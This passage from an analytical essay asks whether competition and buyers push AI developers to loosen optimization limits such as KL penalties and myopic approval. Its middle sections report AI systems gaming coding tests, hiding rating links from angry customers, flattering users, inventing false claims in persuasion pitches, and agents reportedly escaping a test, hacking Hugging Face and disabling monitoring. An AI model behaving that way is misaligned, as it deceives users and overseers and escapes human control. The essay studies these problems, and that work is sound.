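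| Liao and colleagues | Kept it at 0.0001 | Training collapsed without it |
| Han and colleagues | Kept it at 0.001 | To preserve the original model's abilities |
| Hong and colleagues | Weakened it on hard questions | To reason better without losing general ability |
| Li and colleagues | Kept it at 0.04 but capped the charge for each word | To keep factual accuracy and most of the gain in mathematics |
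| Ayoub and colleagues | Kept it but reset the reference model | To prevent sudden collapse |

In this small set of experiments, removing the penalty outright is rare and loosening it is common. The groups that kept some penalty mostly did so because it improved their models by a measure they cared about, as we would expect if the first reply to the objection is right. *DAPO* reports results in mathematics, where Li and colleagues and Hong and colleagues also found that removal helped, but those two groups chose a modified penalty after testing other abilities.

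These are research projects, mostly with small models, and several had help from companies such as Amazon and the phone maker OPPO. The leading developers reveal much less. *DAPO* criticizes OpenAI and DeepSeek for leaving key details of their training out of their public accounts, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the most capable systems had a penalty or how strong it was.

A team that judges its reward hard to game may have little use for the penalty, whether or not it has rivals. But according to Li and colleagues, recent projects dropped the penalty mostly because it kept models too close to their starting point to develop new ways of reasoning. So the teams' motive was mainly performance, as the objection predicts, although they dropped the penalty where checkable answers made the most obvious danger small.

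A checkable answer makes a large difference. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs. No run used a KL penalty. In one set of runs the reward came from testing the programs, and in the others it came from the model's confidence in its answers, which is cheaper because it needs no tests.

The runs rewarded for passing tests improved steadily, reaching 15.4% on a programming benchmark after 100 steps. The best of the runs rewarded for confidence reached 16.6% by step 30 and then declined, and another fell to 9.3% by step 200. The models in these runs learned to give short answers, which make it easy to be confident. By step 100 their answers shrank from about 7,300 word fragments to roughly 1,000 or fewer and lost much of their reasoning.

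That rise and fall is another case of over-optimization, and it happens too quickly for a developer to miss. It suggests that a team can safely do without a KL penalty while it has a reliable way to check results, but will need some limit, even if only early stopping, when it moves to work that is hard to check. Jin and colleagues recommend using confidence rewards only early in training, or spending the resources to run real tests. A firm that trained without a penalty in mathematics and then did the same in legal advice or business strategy would no longer have the reliable check that made this safe.

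### Limits on effort and on foresight

A limit on how long a model reasons can save at least as much money as it costs, because shorter answers are cheaper to produce. Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for a right answer by a number slightly below 1 for each word fragment in the reasoning. If that number is 0.9999, a right answer after 1,000 fragments earns about 90% of the full reward. One of their models, with 7 billion parameters, gave 22% shorter answers on school mathematics problems, and its accuracy stayed at 91.1%.

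They chose the strongest discount that left accuracy in training intact, which partly explains why they found no loss. Stronger discounts did lower accuracy. In Han and colleagues' experiments, a brevity bonus shortened the average answer by a quarter and lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. A firm paying for computation might gladly accept that, and its rivals have the same reason to copy it. But limiting effort offers little protection against a bad proxy, since the models that Jin and colleagues trained on confidence gamed their reward by giving short answers.

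A limit on foresight targets gaming more directly. Farquhar and colleagues, who trained the coding agent that was rewarded for its tests only with an overseer's approval, call their version MONA, for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

Measuring how much this limit reduces performance raises the same difficulty as Carey's experiments. An agent that is free to write easy tests can pass more of them than one that isn't, so comparing agents by tests passed would count honest work as worse performance. The limited agent's finished code may well be better.

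MONA reduces performance most when an early step is valuable for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. For example, an agent might reorganize a program in a way that looks pointless today but saves weeks of work next month. Ordinary training would eventually reward that step, but MONA rewards it only if the overseer recognizes its value in advance. The limit therefore sacrifices little performance while people can follow what the system is doing, and more as its plans become harder for them to judge. Overseers would have found it hard to approve AlphaGo's best moves in this way. A developer whose overseers are good judges could keep such a limit with little loss, but one that hoped to sell plans whose advantages no expert could recognize would lose much more.

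## Whether buyers reward the stronger optimizer

A developer that stops optimizing at the right point has the better product, but this wins customers only if they can tell. If they can't, a rival that pushes the proxy further will look better and make the sale. The best evidence concerns flattery by chatbots. OpenAI once released an unusually flattering model, and controlled experiments have tested how people respond to flattery.

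### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Complaints spread quickly, including reports that it supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI started restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

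OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up is a proxy for a helpful answer, but people sometimes give it just because the answer agrees with them. The main reward signal was a competing reward, not a limit on optimization, but the result was much like over-optimization because the model pleased people in tests and served them worse.

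Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which tracked flattery, had good results, and the small sample of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

Buyers noticed, and within four days they had made OpenAI back down. Yet the users in the trial had approved of the same model. Flattery may be pleasant in a single answer and alarming only over time, or when people compare examples in public. In its first statement, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Public outcry on this scale probably happens only when a famous product behaves in an extreme way, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's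 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The episode is evidence that complaints can make a developer change course, but neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions customers leaving, so it isn't evidence that lost sales played a part.

OpenAI also promised to hold back future models over problems such as flattery, even when user tests look good. That is a kind of early stopping based on expert judgement, and the promise will be hardest to keep when a rival's model does better on the same tests.

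### Preference for flattery in experiments

The withdrawal probably left a lot of milder flattery in place. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from before the update. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer 51% of the time when given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

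Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as a narrator whom Reddit users had blamed in a conflict, then read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table shows the estimated effect of flattery in points, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

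| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Would use it again | Felt in the right | Would try to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher and trusted the source more, even though flattery made them less willing to repair the relationship. They seem not to have recognized the flattery, since many described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't make it less persuasive.

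These results probably overstate how much a developer would lose by selling an honest chatbot. According to an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers told one chatbot in the live chats to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants were choosing between flattery and blanket condemnation, and a balanced adviser might have done better than either. An advantage of half a point is rather small against such an unpleasant alternative. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to resent the criticism.

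Participants also gave their ratings after a single reply or conversation, before they could find out how the advice turned out. The experiments are therefore a fair test of first impressions, which a thumbs-up or a short user trial also records. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and suggest that regulators require audits for flattery before release.

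### Winning sales, votes and attention

Many buyers of AI systems use them to influence other people. A shop that buys a system to write advertisements may be happy with one that misleads shoppers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated three such markets, with language models writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

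El and Zou used two open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters. A model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In the method that generally worked better, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message. Another AI system checked the results for falsehoods and other harmful content. The table shows some results for this method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%.

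| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Falsehoods before training (% of messages) | Falsehoods after training (% of messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66 | 4.79 |

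Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The increases varied in size. Each test used 1,024 products, candidates or stories, so Llama produced only about three more misleading sales pitches, which could easily be chance. Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 false posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

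Lying can't explain most of the gain in sales. Even if every misleading pitch had won its contest, the 2.6% of pitches that misled would account for at most 1.3 points of Llama's 5.93-point gain in win rate. The same calculation for Qwen on social media gives at most 2.4 points out of 7.51. Unless the checker missed a lot, the audience was mainly rewarding better writing, and the falsehoods were a by-product. A seller could probably screen out the false messages and keep most of the extra sales.

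A seller in this simulation would have little commercial reason to avoid false claims, because the simulated customers saw only the pitches and could never discover that a claim was false. Real shoppers can return a product that doesn't match its pitch. El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people, who preferred its pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), but these people saw only the pitches too.

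El and Zou mention a KL penalty as one possible defence. They cite Kaczér and colleagues, who found that it reduced harmful behaviour in models trained on narrow sets of bad examples but made the models perform worse. For a firm selling persuasion, screening the messages would probably reduce performance less than restraining the whole model.

### Models that game their tests

Buyers of coding systems are in a stronger position because they can run the code. A model that learns to pass tests without solving the problem will eventually annoy the programmers who rely on it. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this by writing special-case code for the tests, and attributed the behavior partly to training that had rewarded it. The company later measured how often that model and its Claude 4 successors exploited flaws in coding tasks, which suggests it expected the problem to matter to customers.

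*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares models from several developers in eight settings built to let a model score well by doing something its users don't want. In a customer service task, the model can send the link for rating its performance to friendly customers and leave it out for angry ones. In a data entry task, one file is empty, and the model can invent the missing answer. Two settings are programming problems, each with one incorrect test that an honest solution will fail.

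Every model did some gaming in most settings. Grok 4, from xAI, did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Sonnet 3.7's result is odd because its developer had admitted that the model habitually gamed tests. It suggests that customers had put up with at least as much gaming from other developers' models.

In four pairs of open-weight models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in settings that didn't involve coding and 301% in those that did. Setting a model to reason for longer also raised its overall rate slightly. Buyers pay extra for models that reason well, so their demand may be increasing gaming even though nobody wants it.

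Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured neither sales nor general ability, so their results don't show whether a lower rate of gaming tests hurts a developer. On a flawed benchmark, a lower rate must reduce a model's score. If 5% of the problems on a coding benchmark can be passed only by gaming a faulty test, a model that games 80% of them will score three percentage points higher than an equally skilled model that games 20%. Buyers who choose by the published score will pick the worse product, but those who try both models on their own work may not.

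Outside such benchmarks, reducing gaming may mainly require engineering work. Developers have reduced it by repairing flawed training tasks and giving automated judges more detailed marking instructions. Both improve the proxy without limiting how hard the model optimizes it, so a low rate of gaming isn't evidence that a developer kept an optimization limit.

Buyers can also reduce exploits through their instructions. Telling a model not to use a particular exploit lowered the exploit rate for every model tested except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which started low. In the data entry task, telling models to skip anything they couldn't solve brought the rate below 3% for all of them except Grok, which fell to 7%. These instructions work best when buyers already know which exploit to forbid.

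### What buyers stand to gain from autonomy

Even buyers who recognize a risk may accept it if the reward is large enough. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the American research organization RAND, estimates the reward for letting AI systems act on their own by comparing two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI systems can replace them, and firms can copy the systems as needed. New ideas drive growth in both, but the supply of people limits the number of researchers only in Tool World.

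Sytsma simulated the years from 2025 to 2045 many times with different assumptions. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6) and was about 3.6 times as large by the end. Tool World grew faster in only about 2% of the simulations, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. For Tool World to be the better choice, its safety or other advantages would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP.

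A few simulations with explosive growth account for much of the figure of 3.6. A steady growth advantage of 2.6 percentage points a year makes an economy only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years, and an advantage of 3.8 points makes it about twice as large. Sytsma also assumes that developers in Agent World have solved safety and alignment, so the comparison leaves out the main reason for choosing tools.

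The model measures the value of autonomy, not optimization strength, so an economy of agents with optimization limits might get most of the same gain. If autonomy is worth anything close to the model's estimate, buyers have a strong reason to demand agents, and slightly worse decisions caused by the limits would matter little by comparison. Competition would put much more pressure on a limit that prevented agents from finishing long tasks.

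### Lawsuits

Courts may penalize a harmful product even when buyers don't. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and surrender any profits from them.

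Customers could not have prevented this attack by choosing another product, because the agents escaped from a test that OpenAI was running itself. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Bonta also blames the motive described in the objection from competition, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

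OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. No court has yet decided whether Bonta is right.

Making a company surrender its profits from a risky practice is a limited deterrent. If courts recover the profit three times in ten, the company still keeps 70% of it on average. A fine can exceed the profit and remove the incentive. Bonta's suit may also make developers more reluctant to report problems, since the evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure that some of its agents had disabled monitoring.

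Other suits concern harm to users. In October, eight states accused OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust and then reinforcing their delusions and giving them dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack. The payouts could be large. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). If the states win, OpenAI will have to pay for a harm that users overlooked when they chose the product.

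### Which harms buyers penalize

Buyers help limit harms they can see while using the product, such as absurd flattery or code that crashes. For these harms, the well-chosen limit of Goldilocks' law can make commercial sense, and a developer that over-optimizes may have to reverse course within days.

When harm appears late, buyers' response depends on whether they can trace it to the system and still switch suppliers. If a customer service system hides the rating link from angry customers, the firm using it will see excellent ratings while those customers leave, and may blame its prices. Someone who loses a friend after taking a chatbot's bad advice may never blame the chatbot. A developer that limits how hard its system optimizes can benefit in such markets if independent testers publish how the systems differ, or if buyers run long trials on their own work before they sign a contract.

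Buyers have no commercial reason to penalize harms that fall entirely on others, and they may pay for the behavior that causes them, as a campaign might pay for false but effective messages. Satisfied customers won't stop a developer from loosening its limit, and a developer that bears little of the harm has reason to loosen it even without competitors, as in the earlier shared-harm calculation.

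The same behaviour can cause more than one kind of harm. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. The flattered participants were pleased with the advice, but part of the harm fell on the other person, who was less likely to receive an apology or an admission of fault.

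Harms can also become harder for buyers to see as systems improve. Bonta's complaint cites research OpenAI published in November, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. If OpenAI's own staff have this difficulty, customers will probably catch fewer problems during a product trial, and a developer that keeps limits on optimization will have more trouble showing them the benefit.

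## How rivals respond to a performance gap

A developer that keeps an optimization limit may fall slightly behind a rival that drops it. Researchers use race models, simple games in which players choose between caution and speed, to study whether that gap is enough to make either firm loosen its limits further. Most of these models are about safety in general, so applying them to optimization limits takes some interpretation.

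### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the teams' enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

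To apply this to optimization limits, let *s* be the tightness of the limit, from 0 for no limit to 1 for a limit that rules out disaster. The score falls at a constant rate as *s* rises, so the performance loss from limits is an assumption of the model.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, which gives the leader a margin Δ of 0.3. If the leader chooses *s*, its rival can overtake only by going just below *s* − Δ. The rival would then win safely with probability *s* − Δ, whereas by losing it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

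$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)\,s, \quad\text{or}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

With *e* = 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With *e* = 0.5, it can maintain 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. A leader whose margin is at least *e* can keep the limit fully tight, which quantifies the earlier idea that a leader can use its lead to be more cautious.

Armstrong and colleagues then suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. They calculate the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 2.

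| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The case of total ignorance shows why extra teams usually make things worse. A team that slightly lowers its safety level, *s*, becomes more likely to win but makes its own victory more dangerous. With five teams, it wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom faces that added danger and has less reason to be careful.

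Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak can relax its limit on optimization to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival has to do the same. However, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team is then unlikely to win.

μ measures how much skill matters relative to the performance lost under a full limit. Halving that loss is equivalent to doubling μ. For two teams with an enmity of 1, this reduces the chance of disaster from 33% to 8% if each team knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% if each knows both teams' capabilities. In this model, a limit that reduces performance less therefore helps even if every team adopts it. The earlier contests between quantilizers had no such benefit because they left out differences in skill.

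Sharing the prize also helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous AI profit to good causes. Suppose the firms promise half, and regard a rival's donation, or their own, as 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, an enmity of 1 then falls to 0.625, and the leader in the example above can raise *s* from 0.3 to 0.48. Its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.38, and its rival's from 0 to 0.14, so both should want to sign. The difficulty is enforcing the promise, because a winner rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

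The comparison with optimization limits does not hold where a limit improves the product, as it does when optimization stops at the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve. The model also has a single winner, and only the winner's system can cause harm. In practice, many AI firms sell systems at the same time, and any of those systems could cause harm.

### The same race between quantilizers

A race over an actual optimization limit is easy to construct from the earlier contests between quantilizers, which the higher proxy score wins. Let winning be worth 1, and let each firm expect to bear harm of *k*/*q* from its own system whether it wins or loses. Against a rival at *q*ᵣ, a firm with a smaller *q* wins with probability 1 − *q*/(2*q*ᵣ). Its best reply is

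$$q = \sqrt{2k\,q_r},$$

provided this is below *q*ᵣ.

Suppose *k* is 0.002 and both firms start at *q* = 0.1, where each expects a profit of 0.48. If one firm cuts its *q* to 0.02 while the other stays at 0.1, its expected profit rises to 0.80. The other firm's best reply is to cut its own *q* to about 0.009. The first firm then goes to about 0.006, and both eventually settle at 2*k*, or 0.004. At that point each firm wins half the time and expects harm of 0.5, so its expected profit is zero. If each firm bears only a tenth of the harm its system does, other people bear an expected 4.5 per firm.

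Both firms would have been better off staying at 0.1, but neither could safely stay there alone. This is close to the worst case for a limit, because the firms are equally skilled, the proxy determines who wins every contest, and the harm is as large as the quantilizer's guarantee allows.

### When bringing rivals level backfires

Governments sometimes want to help weaker competitors catch up. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what that does to safety. In their model, firms buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and

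$$\text{odds of a safe outcome} \propto (\text{safety spending})^{\alpha} \times (\text{performance})^{-\theta}.$$

The exponent θ measures the safety tax. Suppose the odds of a safe outcome are 4 to 1 and a firm doubles its system's performance without spending more on safety. The odds fall to 2 to 1 if θ is 1, stay the same if θ is 0, and rise to 8 to 1 if θ is −1. Jensen and colleagues expect θ to be low or negative where the market rewards only safe systems, as with self-driving cars. This would apply to optimization limits when buyers notice the harm over-optimization causes and refuse to pay for systems that cause it.

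They then consider two firms, one twice as productive as the other, and a government that can halve the price of computing power for either. When θ is high, helping the weaker firm brings the two closer together, and both cut corners on safety to get ahead. Helping the stronger firm is better because a larger lead reduces the pressure on it, although helping neither is better still at the highest values of θ in their example. When θ is low, both firms are willing to invest in safety, and the main danger is that a firm far behind will cut corners to stay in the race, so it is better to help the weaker firm.

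That last result holds only if the losing firm can also cause a disaster. If only the winner can, helping the stronger firm is better whenever θ is above −1. Levelling would then be safe only if better performance itself made systems much safer, so a limit that doesn't reduce performance is not enough.

A very large subsidy to one firm avoids the problem because its rivals can no longer compete, so the firm can spend freely on safety. This assumes the firm wants performance only to win. A firm that also earned more from a better system would still have a reason to neglect safety.

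Helping the more careful firm can also backfire. When the firms disagree about how bad a disaster would be, subsidizing the more worried firm often makes the other cut corners to keep up, and the careful firm may not be able to make up for this. Jensen and colleagues found all these patterns by computing equilibria for many combinations of parameter values, so they are regularities in the model, not proven theorems.

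### Racing despite shared ruin

It might seem that a large enough disaster would deter everyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if the loser suffers the disaster too. Two states are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability *p* it works as intended and gives the first state to deploy a prize of *V*. Otherwise both states lose *D*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

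$$\text{leader: } pV - (1-p)D - I, \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-p)D.$$

A state expects the same loss from disaster whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect which option is better. Leading is better than following whenever *V* is above *I*/*p*, but its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. In this range, each state rationally races to deploy something from which it expects more harm than good.

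Suppose *p* is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 500. The region then covers prize values from 12.5 to 137.5. If the prize is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 100, so each prefers to lead. A worse disaster makes the region larger. Doubling *D* to 1,000 raises the upper end to 262.5 and leaves the lower end at 12.5.

The argument uses the follower's payoff as the result of waiting, which assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if a state waits. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *r*, and that otherwise neither state deploys and both get zero. In the example, deploying first is then rational only if *r* is above 30%, or above 65% if *D* is 1,000. So a larger disaster deters a state unless it is sure its rival will deploy anyway.

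Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before a race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of being first. The main difference between the models is whether a state can still affect what its rival does.

A state that believes its system is safer than its rival's has more reason to deploy first. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of working as intended and its rival's has only a 70% chance, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 50 in the original example. That exceeds the cost of 10, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

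In Tan's model, however, states choose when to deploy, and their systems become safer only through more research time. An optimization limit that caused no delay would be much easier to keep. If a limit raised *p* from 0.8 to 0.85, the leader in the example would gain by keeping it even if it cut the prize from 100 to 65, as long as the leader could still deploy first. Shared ruin therefore gives reason to expect states to skip slow testing, but not to drop a limit that takes no time to apply.

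Tan suggests liability or prize-sharing to make the leader wait as long as would be best for both states together. Under liability, the leader would have to risk losing an extra 2*D*, which Tan concedes no one could pay if *D* is the cost of global ruin. With prize-sharing, the follower would need to receive about 48% of the prize in the example.

### Copying whoever is winning

The players in these models calculate their best move, whereas players in evolutionary game theory copy others who are doing well, which may be closer to how firms behave. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) extends an evolutionary model in which some players always take safety precautions and others never do. Those who skip precautions move 1.5 times as fast, but with some probability *r* they lose everything they have gained in a disaster.

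When the prize for finishing is far larger than anything earned along the way, two careful players each get 0.5 of the prize per unit of time, where one unit is the time a careful player needs to finish. If one player is careful and the other is reckless, the careful player gets nothing and the reckless one gets 1.5(1 − *r*). Two reckless players get 0.75(1 − *r*) each.

A population of careful players does better than a population of reckless ones if *r* is above 33%. In an even mixture, though, careful players average 0.25 and reckless ones average 1.125(1 − *r*), so reckless players do better until *r* reaches 78%. Between 33% and 78%, recklessness spreads even though everyone would be better off if all were careful. Below 33%, the players as a group gain from recklessness, but only because the model has no bystanders.

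Reducing how much the limit slows players down hardly helps here. If reckless players were only 1% faster, recklessness would still spread at any risk up to 67%, because a player with even a tiny lead wins the whole prize. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, differences in skill usually outweigh such a small advantage.

Cimpeanu and colleagues found that reckless play becomes less common under almost all conditions when a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Arranging the players on a regular grid made almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a minority of its firms.

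### People in a repeated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people played companies in a race for small sums of money. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. In every round, each player chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

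The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to a fixed maximum. The researchers varied only that maximum.

| Maximum risk of a setback | People analysed | Unsafe moves after the first round |
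|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the participants did not. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played somewhat less safely than the others. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how they played in the race.

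The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant would play unsafe. The odds of an unsafe move were higher after the rival played unsafe than after the rival played safe, about 1.8 times as high if the participant had just played safe and 2.7 times as high if the participant had just played unsafe. The researchers found this while exploring the data and warn against treating it as cause and effect. If firms respond the same way, one that visibly drops its limit could start a chain of imitation. But players in the experiment could see each other's moves, while a firm can't easily see the size of a rival's KL penalty.

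The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. The table shows how being one step further behind changes the odds of an unsafe move, using estimates from the paper's fullest analysis.

| Previous round | Odds of an unsafe move, per extra step behind |
|---|---|
| Both played safe | × 1.34 |
| Only the rival played unsafe | × 1.08 |
| Both played unsafe | × 0.81 |
| Only the participant played unsafe | × 0.84 |

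After a round in which both players had played safe, being a step behind would raise a player's chance of an unsafe move from, say, 50% to about 57%. That effect is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. After participants had played unsafe, those who were behind were, if anything, less likely to do so again. Participants tended to match a rival's unsafe play, but it is much less clear that being behind was enough to make them play unsafe.

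Players also took more risks than the most cautious strategy would, but fewer than theory predicts when the risk is low. Researchers who reconstructed the evolutionary model from the paper found that, at its main setting, it predicts unsafe moves 99% of the time at the lowest risk level, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. Real players made unsafe moves between 56% and 64% of the time at all three levels. A model may therefore correctly predict the direction of a competitive pressure but greatly exaggerate how fully people yield to it.

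### Language models in the same race

That reconstruction comes from a follow-up published in August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game and compared them with the earlier human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

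The models responded differently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84% of the time when leading and 87% when last. Unsafe play did not increase steadily as players were added. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

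Instructions had a far larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive running their company had a particular attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let an AI system make such decisions could apparently make the system cautious or reckless with a one-sentence instruction, whatever the company's position in the race.

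It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. It was not one of the seven models, and those may have done better. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested.

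### How much depends on the prize

The models and experiments show which way competition pushes when payoffs have a certain structure. They can't show that real developers face such payoffs, and changing one rule can reverse the result.

In a nine-round race in the human experiment, with a maximum setback risk of 90%, a player who always plays safe against a rival who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe move against that rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback. The expected payoff is then 99 points, which makes a single unsafe move very tempting.

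If the players divide the prize in proportion to the distance each has covered, and the other rules stay the same, a player who leads by half a step gets 51.4% of the prize instead of all of it. A player who makes one unsafe move can then expect about 56 points, compared with 59 for playing safe. Playing safe also has the higher expected score when the maximum risk is 60%, but not when it is 10%.

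Selling chatbots is probably more like the second game, since several developers have customers at once and a slightly better model doesn't win them all. A race to automate AI research could be more like the first game if a small lead grows into a decisive one. A company could then keep an optimization limit in its products but drop it from the systems it uses to build their successors.

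## What developers have done with costly restraints

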